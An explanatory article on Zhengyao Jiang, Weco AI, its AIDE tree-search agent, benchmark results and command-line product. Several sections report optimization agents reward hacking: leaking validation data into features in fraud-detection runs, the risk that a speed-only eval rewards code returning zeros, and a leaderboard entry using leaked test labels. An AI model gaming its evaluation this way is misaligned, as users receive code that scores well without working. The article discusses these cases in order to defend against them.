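# Zhengyao Jiang, Weco AI and its code-optimization products

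## The founding of Weco AI and how its AIDE agent searches for better code

Zhengyao Jiang is a machine-learning researcher and the co-founder and chief executive of Weco AI, a company whose software improves other programs. The software writes a changed version of a program, runs a test to score it, and repeats this many times, keeping the versions that score best. The method comes from AIDE (AI-Driven Exploration), which Weco released in April 2024 and has since turned into a commercial tool.

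Jiang trained in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. According to his speaker profile from AI Engineer, a conference organiser, his research goes back to work on financial portfolio management in 2017. That work produced PGPortfolio, an open-source program that learns to divide money among investments. In 2019 he and Shan Luo published a method that expresses an agent's decision rules in first-order logic, which makes them easier for people to read. He began his doctorate at University College London in 2020, under Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette. On his student web page, he said he aimed to make reinforcement learning work "with limited online interaction", that is, with few live trials. In a 2023 paper on planning from this period, an agent searched a compressed representation of its possible actions.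 His interest in learning from few trials suits the problem Weco took up, because testing a machine-learning idea usually means training a model, which takes time and money.

Jiang founded Weco AI with Yuxiang Wu, now its chief technology officer and a co-author of the AIDE paper. The British company register lists a London address and an incorporation date of 25 May 2023 (Companies House, *Company Overview for WECO AI LTD (14894509)*). In a conference talk, *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, Jiang (2026) said the company was founded about two and a half years earlier, which would be some months after it was registered. In July 2025 Jiang and Wu announced a seed round of $8 million. According to AI Engineer, Golden Ventures led the round.

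### Agents, metrics and held-out data

A large language model produces text, including program code, in response to a written request called a prompt. On its own, it answers once and stops. A language-model agent runs the model in a loop, where ordinary code sends the prompt, runs the program the model returns, and includes the result in the next prompt. Developers call this surrounding code the harness, or scaffold. In AIDE, a fixed rule in the harness, rather than the model, determines which program to work on next.

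The loop needs a metric, a number that guides its search, such as prediction accuracy, running time or cost. The evaluation, or eval, is the script or test that runs a program and returns that number.

A machine learning model may have memorised the examples it was trained on, so engineers score it on held-out data that was not used in training. If information from the held-out data reaches the training step anyway, the score is inflated. This is called data leakage, and it can happen by accident, for instance when someone fills gaps in a table with an average over every row, including the rows meant for the test. Leakage is a common route to reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a loop that keeps whatever scores best will keep a leak as readily as a real improvement.

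### The algorithm

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat the whole business of engineering a model as one optimization problem. Let S be the space of possible solutions, such as all Python scripts, and let h be a function that takes a script and returns a real number. The goal is the script with the highest score:

```
s* = argmax h(s),  over all s in S
```

"Argmax" means the input at which a function reaches its maximum. When lower numbers are better, as with prediction error, one can maximise the negative. AIDE also requires h to be stateless, meaning that a script's score depends only on that script. This makes any two scripts directly comparable and lets the search return to an old one at any time without replaying the steps in between.

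Nobody can score every possible script, so AIDE samples the space one program at a time. In the authors' notation, T is the solution tree, the record of all programs so far with each linked to the one it came from. The search policy π picks the program to work on next. The coding operator f writes a new program, and the summarization operator Σ condenses the tree into a few notes for the prompt. The algorithm is short:

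```
1  T₀ ← empty tree
2  s ← s₀
3  for n = 1, 2, …, N:
4      sₙ ← f(s, Σ(Tₙ₋₁))
5      vₙ ← h(sₙ)
6      Tₙ ← Tₙ₋₁ plus node (sₙ, vₙ) and edge s → sₙ
7      s ← π(Tₙ)
8  end for
9  return the program with the highest h among s₀ … s_N
```

AIDE starts with an empty tree and an empty script, s₀ (lines 1 and 2), and has a budget of N programs (line 3). For each program, the coding operator takes the current base program and a summary of the tree and returns a new script (line 4), which AIDE runs and scores (line 5). AIDE adds the script and its score to the tree under the program it came from (line 6), then applies the search policy to the whole tree to choose the next base program (line 7). When the budget runs out, AIDE returns the best program of the run, which may not be the last (line 9).

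The coding operator drafts, debugs or improves a program, depending on the base it receives. If the base is the empty script, the operator prompts the language model for a brief plan, which might specify a particular network architecture, and then for a single-file Python program that carries out the plan. If the base is a program that crashed, the operator passes the error log and execution trace to the model, which must fix the fault without changing the approach. If the base is a program that works, the operator tries to improve it. Jiang and colleagues require the model to propose exactly one "atomic" change at this step, such as switching the optimizer or adding a regularization technique. The difference between the old and new scores then measures the effect of that single change, apart from the randomness of training.

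The search policy is a hard-coded rule. AIDE first writes initial drafts until it has as many as the user asked for. It then tries to fix any buggy program within a set debug depth, which limits how many repairs in a row it will attempt. If there is none, it "typically" improves the best working program, according to the paper. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), an outside study of AIDE's behaviour, reports that AIDE picks at random among the eligible buggy programs, and only among the leaves of the tree, which are programs that no other program has been built from yet. *AIDE ML*, Weco AI's open-source version, defaults to five drafts and 20 improvement iterations.

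The summary Σ(T) contains the scores so far, the settings a script tried if it tested several, and debugging hints, such as a mismatch in array shapes. Each prompt also includes a small fixed preview of the data, such as the number of rows and the column names.

### An invented run

The following example and its scores are invented. The task is to predict which customers will cancel a subscription, the metric is accuracy on validation data, and the settings allow three drafts and seven programs in all.

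| Step | Base | Why the policy chose it | What the coding operator did | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₀ | No drafts yet | Draft: logistic regression | 0.74 |
| 2 | s₀ | One draft of three | Draft: boosted decision trees | 0.79 |
| 3 | s₀ | Two drafts of three | Draft: small neural network | crash |
| 4 | s₃ | Drafts complete, s₃ is buggy | Debug: correct the size of the input layer | 0.77 |
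| 5 | s₂ | No bugs left, best score (0.79) | Improve: add a column for months since last payment | 0.82 |
| 6 | s₅ | Best score (0.82) | Improve: double the number of trees | 0.81 |
| 7 | s₅ | Still the best score | Improve: stronger regularization | 0.83 |

At step 4 AIDE uses part of its budget to repair a broken program, even though a working one already leads with 0.79, because the rule places repairs ahead of improvements. If the repair had failed, s₄ would have become the new buggy leaf, and AIDE would have tried again until it reached the debug depth. The change at step 6 made the result slightly worse, so at step 7 the policy goes back to s₅ in the search tree and leaves s₆ where it is. The score of s₆ still enters the summary, so the language model can take into account that more trees did not help. The run returns s₇.

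### Two older approaches

Jiang and colleagues compare AIDE with automated machine learning (AutoML), an established family of tools that choose and tune models by searching a space defined in advance. H2O AutoML, the paper's example, tries six kinds of algorithm, including random forests, generalized linear models and neural networks. It draws hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the number of trees) at random from a predefined grid, then combines the best models into ensembles. Such a search could have found the changes at steps 6 and 7 of the invented run, which only alter settings, but it would not have produced the new column at step 5.

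"AIDE: AI-Driven Exploration in the Space of Code" objects that defining a search space in advance takes expertise and that the search through it is rather brute-force. Searching over code removes the predefined limits but makes the space unmanageably large. The argument therefore depends on the language model knowing the field well enough to steer the search toward programs worth running, and the extra freedom would be worth little with a weak model.

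AIDE also differs from ReAct-style agents in that it gives the model one script and one task at a time. ReAct, a 2023 design, alternates reasoning with actions and appends every observation to the prompt. Formally, such an agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which it chooses each action based on everything it has observed so far. Jiang and colleagues grant that this approach is flexible and covers many kinds of task, but they object that the model must handle the whole problem in one piece and that the prompt grows until it fills the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once.

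A model given only scores and headline ideas cannot look up why an earlier attempt went wrong. Even so, the approach seems to have worked well with the models of the time. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) found that its o1-preview model with AIDE was the strongest setup it tested on 75 contests from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. But a comparison between whole agents cannot separate the effect of the tree from that of the prompts around it.

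### Where the search can go wrong

Always improving the current best program is a greedy policy, which can get stuck. In the invented run, the repaired neural network, at 0.77, gets no further attention while anything scores higher, even though two more changes might have raised it to 0.88. The rule of one change at a time makes this worse. If an idea needs two changes and the first lowers the score on its own, AIDE drops the half-finished version and returns to its parent. The search then settles at a local optimum, a program that no single change improves although better ones exist. Starting with several drafts reduces this risk, but once they are complete, the policy doesn't allow new ones.

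There is some evidence that AIDE's search gets stuck in local optima in practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran AIDE with o1-preview on seven AI research tasks. AIDE outscored the human experts within a six-hour limit, but the humans caught up when given more time. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to a "simple greedy policy that may lead to local optima". On one task, building an agent for programming contests in Rust, AIDE tended to repeat local patches and did not find new strategies. It also did poorly on large codebases and when an improvement took several steps of interaction, as one might expect of a design built on single files and single changes. The explanation is plausible, but Jiang and colleagues do not report testing it by running AIDE with a different policy. In AIDE², a system Weco developed in 2026, one agent rewrites another agent's harness.

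In runs with GPT-4 Turbo, the complexity of AIDE's code dipped slightly at the first step, then rose fairly steadily. The paper suggests that this may reflect deeper problem-solving or additional features. It may also be that code is simply accumulating, since building each program on the previous best one gives the model little reason to remove anything.

The scoring function h is a separate weakness. The formula requires only that h return a number, so if h rewards data leakage, the optimal program will be one that leaks, and a better search will find it sooner. Chance has a similar but smaller effect. The highest of many noisy scores is likely to be partly luck, so AIDE also risks the overfitting that Jiang and colleagues criticize in AutoML.

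In AIDE's machine-learning version, the user describes the goal and the metric in plain English, and AIDE itself generates part of the test, the split between training and validation data. Two programs in the same tree may therefore be scored on different rows, which makes the single fixed h of the theory only an approximation. For their own benchmark, AIDE's developers set aside a further test set, separate from AIDE's internal split. According to Weco's documentation, the commercial product is meant for cases where the user already has or can write "an evaluation script that runs the code and prints the metric".

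In his 2026 talk, Jiang described how Weco had used its optimizer to improve the data preparation in a fraud-detection program. At first, a single function handled both the training data and the data used for scoring. The scores looked excellent, but Weco counted 13 instances of leakage in the best programs across 18 runs of 200 steps each. Seven of them involved numerical aggregates over a user identifier. The team then split the function in two, so that one part learned from the training data alone and the other only applied the result. Weco counted no leaks in another 18 runs. The talk did not explain how the team detected the leaks, and Jiang allowed that an agent could still find a way to reward-hack under the stricter arrangement.

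## The claim that AIDE performed at human level on Kaggle

Entrants in a Kaggle competition receive a dataset and a metric, then submit predictions for a test set whose answers Kaggle withholds. Kaggle ranks the entrants on a leaderboard, and the top finishers may earn bronze, silver or gold medals. Leaderboards often include more than a thousand teams, so developers can use them to compare an agent with people, as Weco did from the start.

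In April 2024 Weco reported that AIDE beat more than half of its human competitors in Kaggle data-science contests, according to OpenAI's paraphrase of the launch report. A later version of the AIDE project page, preserved by the software index ecosyste.ms, describes AIDE as "surpassing 50% of Kaggle participants on average" across more than 60 competitions. "Human level" here means the middle of the leaderboard. In a contest with over a thousand teams, a bronze medal requires finishing in the top 10%, so an agent could meet Weco's standard and still fall far short of a medal.

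### Weco's own test

Jiang and colleagues describe two sets of contests. Weco-Kaggle has 63 competitions involving tables, images and time series. Weco-Kaggle Lite is a subset of 16 simpler ones, all with tabular data. For each contest, Weco worked out the share of human entrants that AIDE had beaten:

```
exceeds % of humans = 100 × (1 − q)
```

Here q is AIDE's position on the leaderboard as a fraction, that is, its rank divided by the number of teams. In a contest to predict hourly bicycle rentals, AIDE ranked 262nd of 3,243 teams. That makes q about 0.0808, so AIDE beat 91.92% of the field. This was its best result on the 16 tasks. In its worst, it ranked 1,126th of 1,294 and beat 12.98%. Weco then averaged the percentages, and did the same for three alternatives:

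| System | Average share of entrants beaten | Contests above the median |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo | 51.38% | 8 of 16 |
| Human using ChatGPT | 41.17% | 3 of 16 |
| H2O AutoML | 35.34% | 3 of 16 |
| AutoGPT, an early general-purpose agent | 32.34% | 0 of 16 |

The alternatives had little chance to do well. H2O AutoML had ten minutes to search for a model in each contest. The human operator instructed ChatGPT only until it produced a valid submission, whereas AIDE is built to keep improving a program after it works. AIDE's ten-point lead is therefore over the operator's first working answer, and an engineer who had kept working with ChatGPT might have closed the gap.

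The average also depends heavily on the bicycle contest. The other 15 results average 48.7%. If Kaggle's usual medal thresholds had applied to all 16 contests, AIDE would have won only one medal, a bronze in the bicycle contest.

All 16 entries in the "Above Median" column of the paper's contest-by-contest table are reversed. The bicycle result, which was above the median, is marked "False", and the worst result is marked "True". The error doesn't change the total, because AIDE finished above the median in exactly half of the contests. The appendix also lists 80 competitions, while the text gives 63.

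On the full set of 63, AIDE beat 48.23% of entrants on average and finished above the median in 31 competitions (49.21%). The project page's figure of 50% across more than 60 competitions is slightly higher than the paper's. AIDE beat more than half of entrants on average only in the easier subset of 16. The difference is small, and both results put AIDE near the middle of the field.

### Who the human competitors were

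Eleven of the 16 contests, and 44 of the 80 in the appendix, come from Kaggle's playground series of practice competitions. A leaderboard ranks everyone who submits, including beginners and people who try one idea and leave. Beating the median entrant in a practice contest is much easier than beating the median professional, and Weco's figures don't distinguish between the two.

Ranks in such contests can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI lists two playground contests, from December 2021 and May 2022, among the known problems with its own benchmark because the top score in each is very close to the median. Both contests are in Weco's appendix. When scores are that close, a tiny gain in accuracy can move an entry up hundreds of places.

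Jiang and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The first is that Kaggle rarely releases its private test data, so Weco scored AIDE on a held-out part of each contest's training data and estimated where that score would have fallen on the real leaderboard. A different test set can shift the percentile. This mainly affects the 48.23% figure, because for the 16 smaller tasks Weco submitted AIDE's predictions to Kaggle by hand in February 2024 and recorded the actual ranks.

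The second limit is contamination, since the language model may have seen old contests' public discussions and winning solutions in training. The team found no significant correlation between AIDE's performance and how recent a contest was, but acknowledged that only live competitions could rule contamination out. Even without contamination, the comparison favored AIDE, because people who entered a contest in 2021 did not have GPT-4 Turbo or anything like it.

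The low cost is the more impressive part of the result. Weco paid at most about $2.50 per task for the language model, and less than $1.50 for most tasks. A middling Kaggle entry at that price could be useful to a company with no data scientist available, whether or not it counts as human level.

### A harder set of contests

OpenAI's MLE-bench, published in October 2024, was a more demanding test, and Weco did not help choose the tasks. OpenAI began with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions, excluded the community-run ones, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. It rated 22 of these as low in complexity, meaning an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time. It rated another 38 as medium and 15 as high, with those rated high taking more than ten hours. Each agent had 24 hours per competition and a machine with one graphics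 processor (GPU).

The main score was the share of attempts that would have earned any medal. AIDE scored 16.9% with o1-preview and 8.7% with GPT-4o. It finished above the human median in 29.4% of contests with o1-preview and 14.4% with GPT-4o.

OpenAI compared these results with Weco's claim and found that the best models available when Weco announced AIDE would have beaten the median in only about 10% of MLE-bench contests, "far short of 50%". It took this as evidence that its contests were harder than those Weco had used. Jiang and colleagues report that AIDE with o1-preview beat the median 59.1% of the time on the benchmark's 22 low-complexity contests, which fits that explanation. Whether AIDE looked better or worse than a typical entrant therefore depended heavily on which contests the tester picked.

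On the same 22 contests, o1-preview won medals in 7.6% of cases without AIDE and 36.4% with it. This is good evidence that AIDE helped, though part of the gain may come simply from extra chances to run and correct code.

More attempts helped in OpenAI's experiments too. o1-preview earned a medal in 16.9% of contests with a single run, and in 34.1% when a medal in any of eight separate runs counted. Running longer helped less. GPT-4o's rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours instead of 24. Adding GPUs made little difference. GPT-4o scored 9.1% with none and 10.2% with two, and in the logs that OpenAI read, it never tried to use the second one.

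During the long runs, the number of medals sometimes fell. OpenAI traced this to AIDE's imperfect way of choosing its best program, which can favour one with a lucky validation score over one that would do better on the real test.

OpenAI also checked for contamination. It rewrote all 75 contest descriptions to make them harder to recognise, and GPT-4o's medal rate fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%. GPT-4o also did no better on contests whose web pages seemed very familiar to it. These results make simple memorisation an unlikely explanation for its scores, although OpenAI said the checks could not rule out subtler effects and might not hold for later models.

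### Four times as many medals

Weco AI has summarised MLE-bench on its project page by saying that AIDE's tree search "wins 4 × more medals" than OpenHands, which it calls the best linear agent. OpenHands is a general-purpose agent for software work. The figure comes from comparing two agents that used different language models, as the medal rates from OpenAI make clear:

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
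|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 4.4% | not tested |
| AIDE | 8.7% | 16.9% |

Weco's "four times" compares AIDE using o1-preview with OpenHands using the weaker GPT-4o (16.9 / 4.4 = 3.8), so both the harness and the model differ. When both harnesses used GPT-4o, AIDE won 2.0 times as many medals. Switching AIDE from GPT-4o to o1-preview multiplied its medal rate by another 1.9. The better model therefore accounts for about as much of the factor of four as the better harness.

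In their introduction, Jiang and colleagues credit AIDE with twice as many medals "when both use GPT-4o", which is the fair comparison. In their results section they write "nearly four times", and the project page gives only this larger figure. Later figures on OpenAI's public leaderboard are a little less favourable to AIDE, with 8.63% against 4.89% for OpenHands using the same model, a factor of about 1.8.

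Even the factor of two doesn't isolate the effect of tree search. OpenHands and MLAB, the third agent in the study, tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, although they were instructed to use the full 24 hours. AIDE's harness kept prompting the model until it had produced 500 programs or time ran out. OpenAI also pointed out that AIDE, unlike the other two, was built for Kaggle contests. A plain loop that kept prompting the model might have produced part of the advantage, but OpenAI did not test one.

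### Against research engineers

METR's RE-Bench, also from 2024, compared AIDE with a much stronger group of people, including researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and leading universities. In *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with Neev Parikh of METR, the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution sorts RE-Bench's seven tasks into three kinds: making programs run faster, lowering a model's error and raising its win rate.

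Although the experts eventually caught up on average, AIDE stayed ahead on one task, writing a GPU kernel (a small program that runs a calculation on a graphics processor). Jiang and colleagues report that AIDE's kernel, written in the Triton language, outperformed those of all nine human experts, even with a human time budget of 64 hours.

The kernel task suits AIDE unusually well because the program is short, each test is quick, and running time is a reliable measure of what the user wants. AIDE can try many versions before a person finishes writing a second. That advantage shrinks when an experiment takes hours or when the main difficulty is finding the right idea, which may be why AIDE's early lead did not last.

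Weco has described the same results in different ways. On the older project page kept by ecosyste.ms, it describes AIDE as "even surpassing the performance of human experts", without mentioning a time limit. On the package page for its command-line tool, Weco says more cautiously that AIDE passes "lower human expert percentiles within hours" and keeps improving, and warns that difficult research tasks take substantial time. The cautious version is closer to what METR found, except on the kernel task.

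### How newer agents compare

AIDE's 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. On OpenAI's MLE-bench leaderboard in April 2026, AIDE with o1-preview scored 17.12%. The top entry, Disarray, scored 77.78%, but its developers acknowledged that it used leaked test labels. The best score without such an acknowledgment was 61.33%, shared by MLEvolve and PiEvolve. In November 2026, *Pro² Agent* (2026) reported medals in 76.0% of the contests and scores above the human median in 84.0%. These results came from a single run with 48 hours per contest, twice the time AIDE had, on better hardware.

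Newer language models explain some of this progress, but AIDE gains little from them. *MARS* (2026) reran AIDE on the 15 high-complexity contests with two Google models. The medal rate was 15.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8% with Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 11.67% for o1-preview on the public leaderboard. With Gemini 3 Pro, AIDE produced a valid submission in only 55.6% of attempts. MLEvolve, also using Gemini 3 Pro, won medals in 42.22% of the same contests in half the usual time. *MARS* presents a competing agent, and its developers had little reason to tune AIDE for the new models. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that by 2026 AIDE's harness was limiting the model's performance.

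In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025), researchers at Meta had already examined which part of the harness was responsible. They treated an agent as a search policy and a set of coding operators. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), they found that more advanced search policies brought only marginal gains when the agent kept AIDE's operators. The Meta team identified the operators as a key bottleneck. It also found a gap between validation and test scores that can mislead the search, which matches what OpenAI saw in its long runs.

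This complicates Weco's explanation that AIDE plateaued on RE-Bench because of its greedy policy. If a better policy adds little on Kaggle tasks, the prompts for drafting, debugging and improving code may explain more of the plateau. However, RE-Bench tasks are different, so the effect of a better policy could differ there.

*FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. A greedy hill-climber, which keeps a change only if the score improves, did nearly as well as the best tree-search agent, and both did much better than the other four. Greedy search tended to do better on tasks with many improvements to find, and broader search on tasks with few. This suggests that AIDE's simple rule was a reasonable choice for Kaggle, where a first draft usually leaves plenty to improve.

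Flaws in the benchmark make all these medal rates less exact than they look. OpenAI has listed problems with 11 of the 75 contests. In four of them, the files given to the agent leak information about the answers. One, in which the task is to predict whether a request for free pizza will succeed, includes a field that reveals the outcome, and OpenAI says it should be dropped. OpenAI has put off the fixes until a second version of the benchmark so that existing results remain comparable.

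Medals are also a coarse measure. *MLE-World* (2026) used AIDE as a baseline on 17 leaderboards and found that the choice of metric could reverse a ranking. AIDE won gold in 11.8% of attempts, twice the rate of a variant called Fusion. But Fusion submitted valid solutions more often (96.1% of the time against 78.4%), and its average percentile was 10.4 points higher. In one image contest, 150 teams had a perfect score of 1.0, so an entry with 0.99996 won no medal. *MLE-World* therefore bases its conclusions on the average percentile. Weco originally chose a measure close to this, and Jiang and colleagues defended it on similar grounds, as finer-grained than medals. Weco's test was weaker in its choice of contests and baselines than in its choice of measure.

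Contests that require specialist knowledge show how much that choice matters. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) tested AIDE and two newer agents, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, on medical-imaging challenges, using models that included GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts. The paper attributes the failures to gaps in both medical knowledge and engineering.

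## From open-source agent to commercial command-line tool

Weco AI offers a free version of its technology, AIDE ML, under the MIT licence, which permits almost any reuse. The company calls AIDE ML the "reference build" of the algorithm and aims it at researchers who want to replicate the paper or try a different search rule. Organisations including Meta and Sakana AI have built research on it. Users control the paid product, the Weco platform, through a command-line program called `weco`. The program's code is also public, but the program relies on Weco's servers, where a language model writes each new version of the user's code.

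AIDE ML takes a dataset and a goal in plain English and writes a machine-learning pipeline from scratch. The Weco CLI starts from existing code and a script that scores it, so it can work on any program with a measurable result. In February 2026, Weco listed GPU kernels first among its applications, followed by machine-learning models and prompts. By September, it listed agent harnesses first and grouped GPU kernels under general performance work. Its home page also advertised optimizing pricing strategies and delivery routes. A run could change only one source file in the February version, but it can now change up to ten together.

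### One run, step by step

Weco's introductory example speeds up a small model written in PyTorch, a library for neural networks. The model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, halves the result, adds up each row and multiplies the total by a constant. The user types `weco run` followed by these arguments:

| Argument | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `--source` | `module.py` | The file Weco may change |
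| `--eval-command` | `python evaluate.py --path module.py` | Runs the evaluation |
| `--metric` | `speedup` | The number to look for in the output |
| `--goal` | `maximize` | Whether higher or lower is better |
| `--steps` | `10` | How many new versions to try |
| `--additional-instructions` | Fuse operations, keep numerical deviation small, keep the code's format | Guidance for the language model |

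To fuse operations is to combine several into one, so that the processor makes fewer passes over the data.

Weco first scores the unchanged file as step 0. At each later step, its server has a language model write a new version, which the CLI puts into `module.py` on the user's machine. The CLI then runs `evaluate.py`, which times the original model and the new one and divides the first time by the second. If the original takes 3 milliseconds and the new version 2, the script prints:

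```
speedup: 1.5
```

Weco searches the printed text for the metric's name and takes the number that goes with it. The format is flexible, so "Final speedup value = 1.5" also works. If the script prints more than 51,000 characters, Weco keeps only the first and last 25,000, so the metric should be printed near the end. The CLI sends the output back to the server, which uses it to guide the next version.

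When a run ends, the CLI offers to replace the original file with the best version it found, according to *Optimizing*, Weco's reference page for these commands. Weco strongly recommends version control or a backup because the CLI also overwrites the file temporarily during the run.

One possible improvement in this example comes from simple algebra. Let x be an input, wⱼ the j-th row of the weight matrix and c the constant:

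```
original:   y = c · Σⱼ (x · wⱼ) / 2
rewritten:  y = x · (c/2 · Σⱼ wⱼ)
```

The original multiplies each input by every row of weights. The rewritten version adds up the rows once and multiplies each input by the total, which takes far less computation when there are many inputs. The two are mathematically equal, but computers round at each operation, so their results may differ in the last few digits. The instructions therefore allow a small deviation instead of requiring identical output.

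### When the script measures only speed

The `evaluate.py` outlined in Weco's *Optimize with the CLI* times both models and prints the ratio, but does not compare their outputs. With a script like this, a model that ignored its input and returned zeros would score higher than any rewrite that still did the computation. The instruction about small deviations wouldn't prevent this, because it only advises the language model and doesn't affect the score. The search would treat the version that returns zeros as its best and build on it.

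The remedy is to withhold the score when the answer is wrong. In outline:

```
difference = largest gap between old and new outputs
if difference > 0.0001:
    print an error and stop
print speedup
```

Both models need the same weights for this comparison, and the script should use fresh random inputs so that the new version cannot simply store the right answers. A loose tolerance would reward a switch to less precise arithmetic, which only some users would want.

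Weco's *Writing Eval Scripts* recommends handling clearly incorrect solutions and printing an error message that helps the model fix them. It also recommends keeping a separate copy of the original code, because otherwise the script may time the new version against itself and always report a speedup of about 1. Google gives stricter advice for AlphaEvolve, its own code optimizer. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* suggests testing winning programs on held-out data after the experiment and checking how long each evaluation takes, since one that finishes in microseconds is suspicious.

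### Control, cost and time

Users of the CLI can approve or rewrite each proposed version before it runs. They can also start a new branch from any earlier step, with new instructions. This lets them work around the greedy policy described earlier by returning to a promising program that AIDE has abandoned.

Users can also have Weco search the web for papers and competition write-ups after the baseline evaluation. Weco uses the resulting report as a main source of ideas for new drafts and a minor one for improvements, but does not use it for debugging. The product therefore still uses AIDE's three operations of drafting, debugging and improving.

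Weco charges for runs in credits. In April 2026 it gave new users 20 free credits, enough for about 100 steps, the default length of a single run. Users can buy more with Weco's *Credits* commands, in amounts above two credits, or set up automatic purchases. They can also supply their own API keys, the codes that give paid access to a model provider such as OpenAI or Google. Either way, the evaluation runs on the user's own computer, and if it involves training a large model, it may well cost more than the credits.

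Weco promised on its home page that users could "Ship breakthroughs overnight", but it warns in the CLI instructions that matching human experts on difficult tasks can take "tens of hours". Slow evaluations alone can take that long, since 200 ten-minute evaluations run one after another need more than 33 hours. Weco can shorten the wait by evaluating several versions at once, if the machine can handle the load.

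### Coding assistants and the Observe dashboard

Many programmers now use AI coding assistants, so Weco supplies add-ons for Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and OpenClaw. Each add-on is a "skill", a set of written instructions for the assistant. The user might type "Use Weco to make this function faster", and the assistant inspects the code, writes the evaluation, starts the run and explains the results. Weco also provides a starting prompt that tells the assistant to propose one measurable target and get the user's approval before it installs or runs anything.

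This is convenient, but it leaves the most important part of the job to a language model. A user who asks for faster code and approves the evaluation without reading it may not notice that it lacks a correctness check.

Weco Observe is for people who already run experiments with their own agent or script. They log each step with the `weco observe` command, and Weco's web dashboard shows the solution tree, code changes and scores. In May 2026 Weco offered it for free. Weco does not control the search in this mode, and a fault on its side will not stop the user's loop.

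The two modes send different information to Weco. Its home page told visitors in April 2026 that "Your data never leaves your machine" and that the CLI sent only metrics and diffs, meaning changes to the code. Weco's *Run vs Observe* describes a wider flow:

| | `weco run` | `weco observe` |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Goes to Weco | Only the snapshots the user logs |
| Evaluation output | All printed text goes to Weco | Only the metrics and notes the user logs |
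| Datasets | Stay on the user's machine | Stay on the user's machine |
| Running the code | User's machine | User's machine |

Weco does not upload datasets, but an evaluation script can still expose their contents through its printed output. For example, if a fraud evaluation prints misclassified payments for debugging, those records go to Weco with the score. Weco tells users to keep secrets and raw sensitive data out of the output. Users can supply their own API keys to choose which company's model writes the changes, but Weco does not present this as a way to keep code off its servers.

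### Results that Weco reports

Weco's best-known customer result comes from its work on Vardera's fraud-detection pipeline. According to AI Engineer, Weco reported in a 2026 case study that the pipeline's F1 score rose by 17.7% and its precision by 18.9%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraud. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of fraud that the pipeline catches.

AI Engineer gives no starting values, so the gains are hard to judge. If the percentages are relative, a 17.7% rise could take F1 from 0.60 to 0.71 or from 0.80 to 0.94. Because fraud is rare, precision in fraud detection can be very low. When precision is far below recall, F1 rises almost in proportion to precision, even if the program catches no additional fraud. The Vardera figures fit that case, but they would also fit a similar improvement in recall.

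Weco's *Dashboard* gives baselines for two demonstration runs. In one, the accuracy of a program that turns pictures of charts into tables rose from 45.33% to 60.02% over 50 experiments. Weco calls this a 32.4% improvement, which is the relative gain; the absolute gain was 14.7 percentage points. In the other, the AUC of a program that detects structural breaks rose from 0.556 to 0.7805 over 120 experiments. AUC is the probability that a program ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5, so the starting program was barely better than chance and had plenty of room to improve. Both final figures are the best of many scores on the evaluation that guided the search, so they may overstate how well the winning programs perform.

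### The evaluation as loss function and data

Jiang compares this kind of work to training a neural network. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors on a set of data. Weco changes code to improve a metric, so the evaluation serves as both the loss function and the data. In Jiang's analogy, the structure of the codebase corresponds to the network's architecture. Two architectures may be able to represent the same function, but one may learn it far more easily. Likewise, how a program is divided into files and functions makes some changes easier for an agent to find than others.

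Jiang concludes that a company with private evaluation data, or a better understanding of what to measure in its field, has an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. He expects that advantage to grow as automated search gets stronger.

The analogy also implies that a score used to guide the search is a training score, so a fair test of the winning program needs further data that the search has never used.

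### The fraud-detection experiment

Weco supports the architecture half of the analogy with the fraud-detection experiment described earlier, which used data from IEEE-CIS, a Kaggle contest based on real card payments. In Weco's published version of the task, *Fraud Detection (IEEE-CIS)*, the program learns from 100,000 payments and Weco scores it by AUC on 25,000 later ones.

Weco compared two interfaces, meaning the functions that the agent had to fill in. The loose interface was a single function that received both sets of payments:

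```
build_features(train_df, val_df)
```

The strict interface had two functions:

```
fit(X_train, y_train)
transform(X)
```

Suppose a customer made payments of $20 and $40 in the training period and one of $600 in the later validation period, and the customer's average payment is a useful feature. Under the loose interface, the agent could join the two tables and get an average of $220, which includes information from the future. Under the strict one, `fit` receives only the training payments, so the agent cannot join the tables there. `fit` stores an average of $30, and `transform` applies it to both sets.

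Weco tested both interfaces with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all 13 leaks it counted occurred with the loose interface. Ten came from per-user statistics, such as averages or counts of distinct values. The other three came from two ways of turning categories into numbers and a graph-based feature.

Written warnings were much less effective. In a GitHub proposal from April 2026, *Add fraud-detection example (IEEE-CIS)*, Jiang reported that agents followed an instruction to fit only on training data in about 67% of runs. The example's starting code, prepared with Claude Code, also joined the two tables until an automatic reviewer from OpenAI flagged the leak.

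The leaks raised AUC by 0.001 to 0.005. Weco expects a full run to raise AUC from 0.9091 to between 0.928 and 0.933, a gain of about 0.02. An increase of 0.005 would equal roughly a quarter of that gain. Weco's expected range for the strict version is the same one Jiang first gave for the loose version, although removing the leaks should have lowered the scores a little.

The experiment covers one dataset and one language model, and several of the 13 instances may come from the same run. The result is still believable because the code shows that the strict interface removes the table the leaks depended on.

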